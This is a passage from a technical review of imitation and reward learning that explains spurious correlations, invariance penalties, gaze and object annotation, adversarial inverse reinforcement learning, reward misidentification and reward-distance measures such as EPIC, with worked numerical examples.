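With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, the code correctly predicts the doctor's decision for 90 percent of patients in the pooled data, and the oxygen level does so for 80 percent. Ordinary cloning therefore learns to rely on the code. At a third hospital, the code matches the doctor's decision for only 20 percent of patients, so this policy would too, whereas a policy that used the oxygen level would still be right for 80 percent.

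Arjovsky and colleagues' loss adds a penalty to the prediction error. For a predictor Φ, it is the sum over all settings e of

Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²,

where Rₑ is the prediction error in setting e, w is a number that scales the prediction up or down, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The slope is zero when no rescaling would improve the prediction in that setting. A predictor that uses only the code fits the pooled data best with log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20. But hospital A's data favour 2.94 and hospital B's favour 1.73, so rescaling would help at both and the predictor incurs a penalty. With oxygen alone, the best log-odds are ln 4 at both hospitals and the penalty is zero. A predictor that ignores all its inputs also avoids the penalty, which is why the loss has to include the prediction error.

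If the code agrees with the doctor 90 percent of the time at *both* hospitals, its relation to the decision is the same in every training setting, so it incurs no penalty. It also predicts the decision better than oxygen does, so the method keeps it, however many patients these two hospitals supply. The method could also keep a brake lamp if the recordings came from several towns with similar traffic, because the lamp works the same way in every car.

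In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) adapted the idea to imitation from recordings alone. They assume that no hidden variable influences the expert, that the expert's action depends only on features s common to all settings, and that the settings differ only in other features. A shared encoder extracts s for the policy, and a separate encoder for each setting extracts the remaining features. A classifier is trained to predict from s which setting an observation came from, while the shared encoder is trained to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. Other parts of the loss make s independent of the remaining features, require the two together to predict the next observation, and keep the policy close to situations that the expert visited.

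The classifier detects whether the features have the same *distribution* in every setting, whereas the table above compares their relation to the action. In the hospital example, half of the patients have the code at each hospital, so the code alone would not help the classifier tell the hospitals apart. But if hospital B had sicker patients, the oxygen level would reveal the hospital, and the encoder would learn to discard a real cause. Bica and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the causes have the same distribution in every setting. Arjovsky and colleagues had already warned that matching distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance.

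Bica and colleagues tested their method on intensive-care records, where the actions were doctors' decisions about ventilation. They added 20 variables that matched the doctor's action with probability 0.1 in one training set, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test set. Their method predicted 85.5 percent of the test actions correctly, compared with 78.3 percent for cloning and 79.1 percent for cloning with Arjovsky and colleagues' penalty. This result is open-loop because nobody can rerun a patient's treatment. The method also earned higher returns than competing methods on three simulated control tasks and an Atari game. The game was a mild test because the training images were tilted ten degrees left or right, and the upright test images fell halfway between.

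Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many settings Arjovsky and colleagues' approach needs. They proved that, in a model where the observation is a linear function of the underlying features, the approach finds the right predictor if there are more settings than spurious dimensions, and otherwise relies on spurious features. For nonlinear functions, they constructed a predictor that nearly matches the ideal one in training but gets almost everything wrong where the spurious correlations reverse. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that a common form of the method can fail even with infinitely many settings. These results do not apply directly to the loss used by Bica and colleagues, who give no error bound for it. Their method worked with 20 spurious variables and two settings, but all 20 had the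 same relation to the action within each setting, which probably made them easier to detect.

The method needs recordings from at least two settings, with labels showing which setting each one came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling all the data together destroys this information.

### Where the demonstrator looks

Human demonstrators can supply information about causes while they do the task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded the eye movements of people playing Atari games and driving in CARLA, and used the recordings to train policies with a method called GABRIL. They assume that changing a spurious feature does not change where the expert looks.

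An eye tracker below the screen records the point of gaze in each frame. The researchers turn these points into a mask that is brightest where the person is looking, with fainter spots for where the person looked shortly before and afterwards. They also compute an attention map from the policy's last convolutional layer, which shows which parts of the image activate the network most. Training minimises

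cloning loss + λ × average of (attention map − gaze mask)².

The finished policy does not need an eye tracker.

The table gives the average improvement over cloning on 15 games. It includes GMD, an earlier method that drops parts of the feature map based on gaze.

| Method | Games without the digit | Games with the digit |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
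| OREO and GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD and GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

Combining GABRIL with OREO helped more in the ordinary games than in those with the digit, where it added only about two points to GABRIL's average. With the digit, the combination outscored either method alone in eight of the 15 games. In RoadRunner it scored lower than cloning. The 179 percent reported for Atari in the paper's abstract compares GABRIL's improvement with those of other methods and is not an increase in score.

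Gaze also did not undo most of the harm from the digit. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the digit scored lower than plain cloning without it. In DemonAttack, the digit cut cloning's score from 734 to 263. GABRIL raised it to 437, and combining GABRIL with OREO raised it to 578.

In CARLA, GABRIL's driving score was 8.2 percent higher than cloning's on familiar routes and 8.5 percent higher under new combinations of weather and lighting. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one model per method there, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gain. They also say that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem. Even if the policy attends only to the car ahead, successive views of that car can still reveal the policy's last action.

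### What the demonstrator points out

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, ask demonstrators to identify the relevant objects directly. Their example is a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside it. Suppose the bowl is always 20 centimetres to the left of the cup. Let c and b be the distances of the cup and the bowl from the left edge of the table, so that b = c − 20 in every demonstration. The robot's hand should go to c, but the rule

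hand position = (1 − k) × c + k × (b + 20)

fits every demonstration perfectly, whatever the value of k. With k = 0 the robot follows the cup, and with k = 1 it follows the bowl. If the cup is at 30 centimetres and somebody moves the bowl to 50, the hand goes to 30 with k = 0, to 50 with k = 0.5 and to 70 with k = 1.

In matrix form, if Z contains the recorded inputs and the weights W fit the actions, then W + V fits them equally well for any V with ZV = 0. More demonstrations with the same spacing do not narrow the choice of V. The weights are undetermined only if some inputs are an exact linear function of others, so Dai and colleagues go too far in saying that any correlation between inputs has this effect. In this example, one precise demonstration with a different spacing would show that k is zero. With weaker correlations and imprecise demonstrations, the data determine the weights,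 but estimates from a small dataset may be poor.

CIVIL assumes that people act only on relevant features and can say which objects those features belong to. The demonstrator attaches small printed markers to important objects so a camera can track their positions, and also names relevant objects aloud. Training then has two phases.

1. A segmentation model finds the marked and named objects, and the program blacks out the rest of each image. An encoder turns the masked images into features for the policy. The loss combines the error in predicting the expert's actions with the error in recovering the markers' positions.
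2. A second encoder learns to produce the same features from the full images, with the markers painted out. It replaces the first encoder when the robot works alone.

The second phase could bring the shortcut back. The full images still show the bowl 20 centimetres from the cup, so the second encoder could infer the cup's position from the bowl's. Dai and colleagues can add "play data", which are images of other arrangements with the relevant objects identified but no demonstrated actions. If the bowl and the cup move independently in these images, the encoder has to locate the cup directly.

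In a simulated task, the demonstrations showed a red block on the left or right of a table but never in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. However, CIVIL's play data used random arrangements, so its second encoder may already have been trained on blocks in the middle. On a physical robot, CIVIL did better than two other methods on four tasks in which an irrelevant object had appeared with the target during training. Like CIVIL, one of these methods was given the identity of the relevant objects, but it succeeded less than 15 percent of the time on every task. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to the method having to locate the objects while the robot was moving, which it often failed to do when the gripper touched them.

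They also tested whether the extra information is worth the demonstrator's time. Ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each method. They averaged about 11 ordinary demonstrations and about nine with markers and speech. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of the pooled data. CIVIL brought the cup to the machine in more than 77 percent of tests, compared with about 40 percent for cloning.

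### Whether people look at or name the real causes

These results are only indirect evidence that people can identify the causes of their own actions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that spurious features do not affect gaze, but acknowledge that even experts get distracted. They told players to look only at the screen and discarded episodes in which a player was distracted. They describe the digit as an addition to the training images, so the players may never have seen it. If so, the results do not show that people ignore a distracting object in front of them.

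GABRIL's gains in the ordinary games suggest that gaze contains useful information, but making a network concentrate on a few regions might help even if the regions were partly wrong. Training with gaze from the wrong frames would help separate these explanations. Gaze also shows where a cause is but not what matters about it, since a driver may look at a traffic light the same way whether it is red or green.

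The participants in the CIVIL study evidently identified objects well enough to improve the robot's performance, but the task of making coffee made this easy, because a cup and a coffee machine are obvious choices. Eight of the ten had also interacted with robots before. The study measured the robot's success and the participants' opinions of the method, not whether they had named every object that influenced them. Dai and colleagues note that people may forget an important object or name an irrelevant one, and that some visual cues are subconscious and hard to put into words. Forgetting an object is the more serious mistake in CIVIL, because the mask then hides a real cause from the policy throughout the first phase, whereas naming an irrelevant object only leaves visible something that would be in the input to ordinary cloning anyway.

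A more direct test would be to change one object at a time and record whether the person acts differently. Researchers could then compare the objects that affected the person's actions with those the person had looked at or named.

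## Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward instead of copying actions. Many of its algorithms let the learner act during training, so if a policy repeats its own past actions, it behaves badly and training corrects it. Acting during training doesn't help when the spurious feature accompanies success whatever the learner does.

### Comparing the learner's behaviour with the expert's

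Abbeel and Ng introduced feature matching for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It compares whole trips instead of single actions. In the earlier traffic-light example, suppose the light is red for 40 seconds and green for 20, and the expert sets off as soon as it turns green. A clone that repeats its last action stands still for all 20 seconds of green. The two features are seconds spent moving on green and seconds spent standing on green, and the procedure runs as follows.

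1. The current policy drives, and the algorithm counts its features. The expert's counts are (20, 0) and the clone's are (0, 20).
2. The algorithm looks for the weights that put the expert furthest ahead, among all weights whose squares add up to at most 1. The best weights are proportional to the difference in counts, (20, −20), so they are 0.71 and −0.71.
3. The policy trains on this reward and learns to set off on green.
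4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the counts match.

Someone has to choose the features, and the method can miss any mistake that leaves the feature counts unchanged. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced the fixed features with a classifier network, D(s, a), which estimates the probability that the learner, and not the expert, produced action a in situation s. Its method, GAIL, cycles through three steps.

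1. The policy acts and records its situations and actions.
2. The classifier trains to increase the average of log D on the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on the expert's.
3. The policy takes a small reinforcement learning step that lowers the total of log D over the rest of each attempt.

Only the copying policy stands still at a green light, so D is close to 1 when it does. Step 3 also sums log D over later time steps, so the policy learns to avoid actions that lead to such situations.

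Ho and Ermon show that GAIL trains a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure, which is how often the expert takes each action in each situation. If the learner observes the full state, only one policy has that occupancy measure, and cloning would converge to the same policy with unlimited data. The two methods therefore differ in how they treat imperfect policies. Cloning measures a policy's errors in the expert's situations, while GAIL also accounts for the situations those errors lead to.

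This would explain why GAIL, given about 1,500 episodes of practice, worked despite the planted previous action in the Hopper test of de Haan and colleagues. Hopper is the only one of their tasks on which GAIL succeeded. It never exceeded chance on the Atari games, and they did not run it on MountainCar because standard implementations could not handle discrete actions.

Ho and Ermon did not add a spurious feature to their own tests. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance. However, GAIL needed about as much practice as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert with the true reward. On Reacher, a simulated arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

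Practice also cannot give the learner information that only the demonstrator has. In the earlier game with a prize and a frog, no choice of weights would let the learner find the prize more than half the time.

### The red mat

Suppose a robot stands on square 6 of a corridor with ten squares, and its goal is square 10. In every demonstration, a red mat covers square 10. Each trial lasts ten moves, and after each move the algorithm records whether the robot is at the goal and whether it is on the mat. The expert arrives on the fourth move and stays, so both counts are 7. The total reward is

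7 × (weight of the goal) + 7 × (weight of the mat).

The rewards "reach the goal", with weights (1, 0), and "be on the mat", with weights (0, 1), both give the expert 7. They agree on every other path through this corridor too, because the robot always touches the goal and the mat together. Practice in the corridor therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards, whereas it can expose a policy's reliance on the brake lamp, which stops predicting correct braking once the policy drives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards fit the same behaviour.

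Feature matching gives the two features equal weights. If an early policy has counts of (2, 2), the difference from the expert is (5, 5), so both weights are 0.71. The policy trained on this reward goes to square 10 and matches the expert exactly.

Now somebody moves the mat to square 3, three moves from the start. The robot can collect seven counts at the goal or eight on the mat, but it does not have time to do well at both.

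| Destination | Counts (goal, mat) | Reward for the goal only | Reward for the mat only | Inferred reward, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, square 10 | (7, 0) | 7 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Mat, square 3 | (0, 8) | 0 | 8 | 5.7 |

A policy trained on the inferred reward goes to the mat and never reaches the goal. A clone that had learned to move right would still have reached it, so inferring a reward is not always safer than copying. The failure depends on where the mat is. If the mat were on square 1, it would be five moves away and worth only 4.2, so the robot would go to the goal and a test with the mat there would not reveal the problem.

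### Separating the reward from the dynamics

An inferred reward can also depend on how the training environment responds to actions. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for every press of the "right" button explains the demonstrations too, since pressing "right" at the end wall keeps the robot on square 10. If an engineer swaps what the buttons do, a robot that maximizes this reward goes to the wrong end.

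Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this problem to reward shaping. For any function Φ of the state, adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a task without end, the additions cancel from one step to the next and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. But if the learned reward depends on the action instead of s′, it has built in where that action used to lead. When the action leads elsewhere, the terms no longer cancel.

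Their algorithm, AIRL, trains a classifier like GAIL's, but gives it a fixed form:

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

In this version, D is the probability that the expert produced the step. The function h can absorb the shaping, and engineers keep g as the reward. GAIL does not provide a usable reward, because its classifier ideally ends up outputting 0.5 everywhere.

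Fu and colleagues prove that if a reward depends only on the state and gives the right policy in the training environment, it also gives the right policy under any other dynamics, provided two conditions hold. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and the training dynamics must link every state to every other. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them.

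In one test, a simulated point had to go around the left side of a wall in training and the right side afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led it to the goal. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had two legs disabled and shrunk. A policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for GAIL's original policy and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. But restricting the reward to states can lower scores when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 891.9 with the restriction and 1839.8 without it.

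AIRL would not solve the mat problem, because being on the mat is part of the state. The theorem covers new dynamics among the same states, but square 10 without a mat is a state that never appeared in the training data.

### Demonstrations from several settings

A second set of demonstrations, with the mat on square 3, would help. The expert's counts are then (7, 0), while the policy with equal weights gets (0, 8). The difference is (7, −8), so feature matching shifts weight from the mat to the goal. If the two weights are positive and add up to 1, the expert's choice is optimal only when the goal's weight is at least 8/15, or about 0.53. With the mat on square 5, next to the start, the threshold would be 10/17, or about 0.59. Each new setting can rule out more rewards, and how many it rules out depends on the setting.

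*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that first picks environments that rule out different rewards, then asks in each one for feedback that takes little effort to give. With the same feedback budget, its policies lost substantially less reward in new environments than policies from methods that spread the feedback uniformly.

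When the recordings already exist, engineers can group them by source. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, apply the invariance penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues to groups of demonstrations from different experts. They assume that all the experts perform the task nearly optimally and share its true goal, but have different preferences about how to reach it. In the simplest form of their method, the penalty for each group is

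(the group's average features − the average features that the reward model predicts)².

Suppose 80 demonstrations reach a goal by a northern route and 20 by a southern one. A reward fitted to the pooled data can favour the northern route, so that the model predicts it 80 percent of the time. If training penalises the squared difference between each group's average for a feature and the model's prediction, the northern-route feature adds a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 for the northern group and 0.8² = 0.64 for the southern one. "Reached the goal" adds no penalty because its average is the same in both groups and in the model's predictions. Training therefore favours features that the groups share, but these can include spurious ones, such as a mat that is always at the goal.

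Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots by learning a reward, changing each robot's body mass, and training a new policy on that reward. The table gives the true reward these policies earned on four of the five robots, with AIRL as the underlying method. The smoothness penalty discourages sharp changes in the reward and does not use the groups.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
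|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | −3 ± 1 | 3388 ± 1586 | 4163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3383 ± 234 | 3335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 2046 ± 461 | 4389 ± 727 | 4478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4452 ± 1759 | 1789 ± 1643 | 5108 ± 119 |

On the first three robots, the smoothness penalty accounts for most or all of the improvement, much of which may therefore be unrelated to invariance. The Humanoid result is better evidence for the invariance penalty. However, Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, which makes the comparison more favourable to their method. They also varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions. The robot tests therefore had no known spurious feature like the mat, so they do not show whether the penalty would remove one.

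### Moving the object instead of the robot

People usually correct a robot by pushing its arm, but they can also move objects around it, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) describe in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. In their example, an arm should stay away from a laptop with a cup beside it. Pushing the arm away increases its distance from both objects, so the correction does not show which one mattered. If the person moves only the laptop and leaves the arm's path fixed, the arm's distance from the cup stays the same, so the cup cannot explain the correction.

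Each correction in the method is a series of positions that runs from bad to acceptable, and a network learns a cost that falls along the series. When the corrections moved the arm, every network tested assigned a high cost to the area around both objects. When the corrections moved the laptop, one network learned a cost close to the true one. Its inputs included hand-built measurements of the gripper's position relative to each object. Two networks that had to learn these relations assigned a high cost to too wide an area, and an older method could not link the cost to the laptop at all. Corrections that moved the laptop therefore helped only when the network could represent what had changed.

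Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections themselves and have not yet studied how other people would choose between moving the robot and moving an object. The person must also suspect the right object, because somebody who wrongly blamed the cup would move it, and the robot would learn to avoid the cup.

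## Rewards learned from comparisons of robot behaviour

A comparison of two attempts by a robot shows only which one is better, not why, so it carries at most one bit of information. Moving a laptop in front of the robot, by contrast, shows it what was wrong with its path. Given enough comparisons, a reward model can still learn to predict very accurately which attempt people will prefer. Tien and colleagues studied what happens when reinforcement learning then maximises the model's scores. They use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts held-out comparisons well, but that leads a policy maximising it to behave badly as measured by the true reward. This differs from goal misgeneralization, in which a policy learns the wrong goal even though its training reward is correct.

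### The spoon behind the head

One of the simulated robots brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Let d be the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. Suppose the true reward is −\|d\|, which rises as the spoon gets closer to the mouth from either side, but the model has learned −d instead.

| Spoon's position d | True reward −\|d\| | Learned reward −d |
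|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −2 | +2 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the face, so they predict the same choice for every pair of positions there. They differ only behind the head, where few or none of the recorded attempts go. Suppose 1 percent of the held-out pairs compare d = 1 with d = −2. The learned reward wrongly gives d = −2, the position behind the head, a probability of exp 2 / (exp 2 + exp(−1)), or 0.95, of being the better one, but its accuracy on the whole test set is still 99 percent.

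Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise its score. Under −d, the score keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head, so training leads the policy to positions that the comparisons did not cover.

This case differs from the brake lamp because the spoon's position does affect the true reward. The model uses the right input but has learned the wrong function of it. The full reward also has terms for spilled food, force and other things, but Tien and colleagues found that their model had learned to reduce the signed distance in this way.

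### Accurate models and failed policies

The main tests covered three tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. Feeding is the spoon task, and in Itch Scratching a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on each task's true reward, then replaced between 0 and 100 percent of its actions with random ones to produce 324 attempts of varying quality. A program compared every pair of attempts by true total reward, giving 52,326 comparisons. The researchers trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these comparisons, then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps.

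The table gives averages over three training runs. The last two columns show how highly the *learned* reward scores each policy.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned score of first policy | Learned score of second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
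| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

A policy can do badly because its reward is wrong or because reinforcement learning failed to maximise that reward. The last two columns rule out the second explanation. On all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the good policy did, so even a perfect optimiser would not have chosen the good policy.

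HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, provides an example of optimisation failure. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward gave 816 to the policy trained on the true reward and only 191 to the policy trained on the learned reward. This ranking was correct, and better tuning of the reinforcement learning might have produced a good runner. With only 780 comparisons, the learned reward ranked the policies in the wrong order. Tien and colleagues attribute the better result with more data to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives directly as an input.

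More comparisons helped less on the three main tasks. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 percent on Feeding, but only from 4.0 to 10.0 percent on Reacher and from 0 to 1.3 percent on Itch Scratching. All 52,326 comparisons come from only 324 attempts, and comparing the same attempts in more ways adds no new behaviour.

In Reacher, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it scored the folded, spinning arm much higher than either.

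Because a program produced the labels, human error cannot explain these results, but the results also do not show how often reward misidentification happens with human raters. Nor do they show how often it happens with attempts generated in ways other than adding random actions to an expert's.

### What makes the failure more likely

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions, starting with distractor features, which are inputs that do not affect the true reward. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and on the torques, but the model also receives the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing all of these distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Held-out accuracy also rose slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the distractors. In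 Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the main error there concerned the spoon's distance from the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

Larger networks did not reliably perform better. Only Feeding, with the largest dataset, improved steadily as network size increased, and with 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to do worse.

Labelling errors did more damage. The tests simulated four kinds of imperfect rater.

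- A *stochastic* rater chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so close calls often go wrong.
- A *myopic* rater gives less weight to earlier moments. With the discount of 0.99 per step in the tests, a reward 100 steps before the end counts about 37 percent as much as one at the end.
- A *skipping* rater gives no answer when both attempts are poor.
- A *mistaken* rater gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

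With all four, test accuracy stayed high but the resulting policies got much worse. With the stochastic and skipping raters, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that had trained on less data and reached 98.5 percent. Rare errors were enough to cause harm, as the stochastic rater mislabelled fewer than 3 percent of comparisons in one of the tests. Noise and distractors together did more harm than either alone.

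The reward model may also lack an input that the rater responds to. In one version of Feeding, it received no information about the food, such as how much had reached the mouth or the floor. The robot trained on its reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.3 percent when the reward model received the food information. The 97.3 percent is far above the 60.3 percent in the main results, so this test presumably used a different configuration from the main one.

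A policy trained on the *true* reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time without observing the food. A policy can learn to hold the spoon level without tracking each piece of food, as long as its reward falls when any spills. Learning the reward is harder, because the reward model has to account for why one attempt was better than another. If two attempts move the spoon in much the same way but only one spills, the model can fit the choice only by using some other difference between them. In the test, the learned reward depended on a joint angle and on two parts of the robot's action that have no bearing on the true reward.

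Itch Scratching was difficult for another reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The model received all the necessary measurements, including those from the previous step, but did not learn this rule. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors did not solve the problem. When Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched, performance rose sharply. They suspect that the network relies on a few variables that correlate with success throughout an attempt, and so never learns a rule in which each variable matters only in certain circumstances.

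### Reading a learned reward with saliency maps

Training a policy and watching it is an easy way to detect reward misidentification, but it takes time, may be dangerous on a real machine, and can make a wrong reward look correct. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three states A, B and C from best to worst, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

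A saliency map shows how the learned reward responds to each of its inputs. Tien and colleagues run the trained policy and calculate the gradient of the reward with respect to every input at every step. A positive gradient means a small increase in the input would raise the reward. In the spoon example, the gradient of −\|d\| with respect to d is −1 in front of the face and +1 behind the head, while the gradient of −d is −1 everywhere. The mistake is therefore visible when the gradient keeps the same sign as the spoon passes the mouth. Tien and colleagues saw this pattern in the Feeding model.

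An input with a small gradient can still have a large effect on the reward if it varies widely. In Reacher, the gradient for joint speed was only slightly positive, reflecting a weak link between speed and reward in the recordings. If each unit of speed added 0.1 to the reward, an arm that reached a speed of 5 in the recordings would gain 0.5, which would hardly affect the comparisons. A policy that learned to spin the arm at a speed of 100 would gain 10. Tien and colleagues therefore also mapped how widely each input varied while the policy was acting, and joint speed had a very large range.

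A person can interpret such a map only if they know what the gradients should be. This is feasible for a named quantity like joint speed but would be much harder for the pixels of a camera image.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which measures how different two reward functions are without training a policy on either. Reward functions are hard to compare because ones with very different values can produce the same best policy. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists three changes to a reward that affect neither the best policy nor the EPIC distance: multiplying it by a positive number, adding a constant, and adding the shaping terms described in the previous section.

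The calculation has two steps. The first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The symbols have the same meaning as in the previous section. The average is over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently at random. Its terms cancel anything that shaping has added to the reward.

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

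√((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The choice of coverage distribution can determine the result, as the spoon example shows. If the reward depends only on the position the spoon reaches, EPIC's first step only subtracts a constant. Suppose that, both in front of the mouth and behind the head, the spoon is equally often 1, 2 or 3 units from the mouth. The EPIC distance between −\|d\| and −d then depends on how often the spoon is behind the head.

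| Share of positions behind the head | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Half | 0 | 0.71 |
| All | −1 | 1 |

An engineer who tests the learned reward on positions from the recorded attempts could thus conclude that it is perfect, but would find it as wrong as possible on positions from a policy that has moved behind the head.

Tien and colleagues calculated the distance to the true reward on both kinds of data. The table is best read in pairs because the policies visited different states in each test.

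| Reward model | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on states from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels (Feeding) | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Stochastic rater (Feeding) | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Food observed (Feeding) | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food not observed (Feeding) | 0.684 | 0.699 |

In the first two pairs, the model closer to the truth on its training data is further from it on the states that policies visit. In the third pair, the model without information about food is far from the truth on both, so a check on the training data alone would have been enough to find that problem.

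Gleave and colleagues deliberately demonstrated the same weakness by building a reward called Mirage for the walled maze in which Fu and colleagues had tested AIRL. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way place, where it is higher than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert. It was 0.397 on transitions from a mixture of the two policies, which sometimes got around the wall and then wandered. Policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

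Gleave and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much true reward a policy loses by maximising the wrong reward function. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance times a number K, chosen so that no transition is more than K times as frequent under the policies as in the coverage distribution. K plays much the same role as C in the bounds of Spencer and colleagues. If the policy goes behind the head but the coverage distribution contains no positions there, no finite K exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

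The maze results are also evidence that comparisons can work well. A reward learned from synthetic comparisons was close to the true reward under all three coverage distributions, with distances of 0.06 to 0.10. Policies trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as those trained on the true one, and they also did well in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

Very broad coverage creates a different problem for learned rewards. The first step of EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The reward network was never trained on anything like this, so its output is arbitrary. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could really follow.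 It predicted policy performance better than EPIC on two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robot arm. But because DARD leaves out impossible transitions, it will miss differences between rewards on transitions that only become possible later. Wulfe and colleagues recommend it for physical environments whose dynamics are unlikely to change much.

*STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC and similar measures are not "sound", meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of rewards that policies can achieve. This is compatible with the bound of Gleave and colleagues, because their bound scales with the size of the reward function instead of that range.

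All these distances require a second reward to compare the learned one with, and outside a benchmark nobody has the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another, since a reward that several methods arrive at is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the methods used the same recordings, because they could all have learned −d.

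### Removing inputs and teaching features

Tien and colleagues' results on distractors suggest asking someone who knows the task which inputs are irrelevant, then removing them. This worked in Reacher. But it requires the same knowledge as covering the dashboard in the car example, and it doesn't correct mistakes about a real cause, such as the spoon's distance.

The "scratched" input suggests a second fix, which is to supply features that a network has trouble building from raw measurements. Somebody has to program each feature, unless people can teach it to the robot directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed doing this with "feature traces". In one example, a robot carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes its arm away. If none of the robot's existing features explains the push well, the robot asks for traces of the missing one.

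1. The person moves the arm to a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, and then guides it to a place where the feature is absent.
2. Every state along the trace should have a higher value of the feature than the states after it. A trace of 21 states therefore yields 210 ordered pairs, and ten such traces yield 2,100.
3. A network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. Extra pairs encourage all traces to start at the same value and end at the same value.
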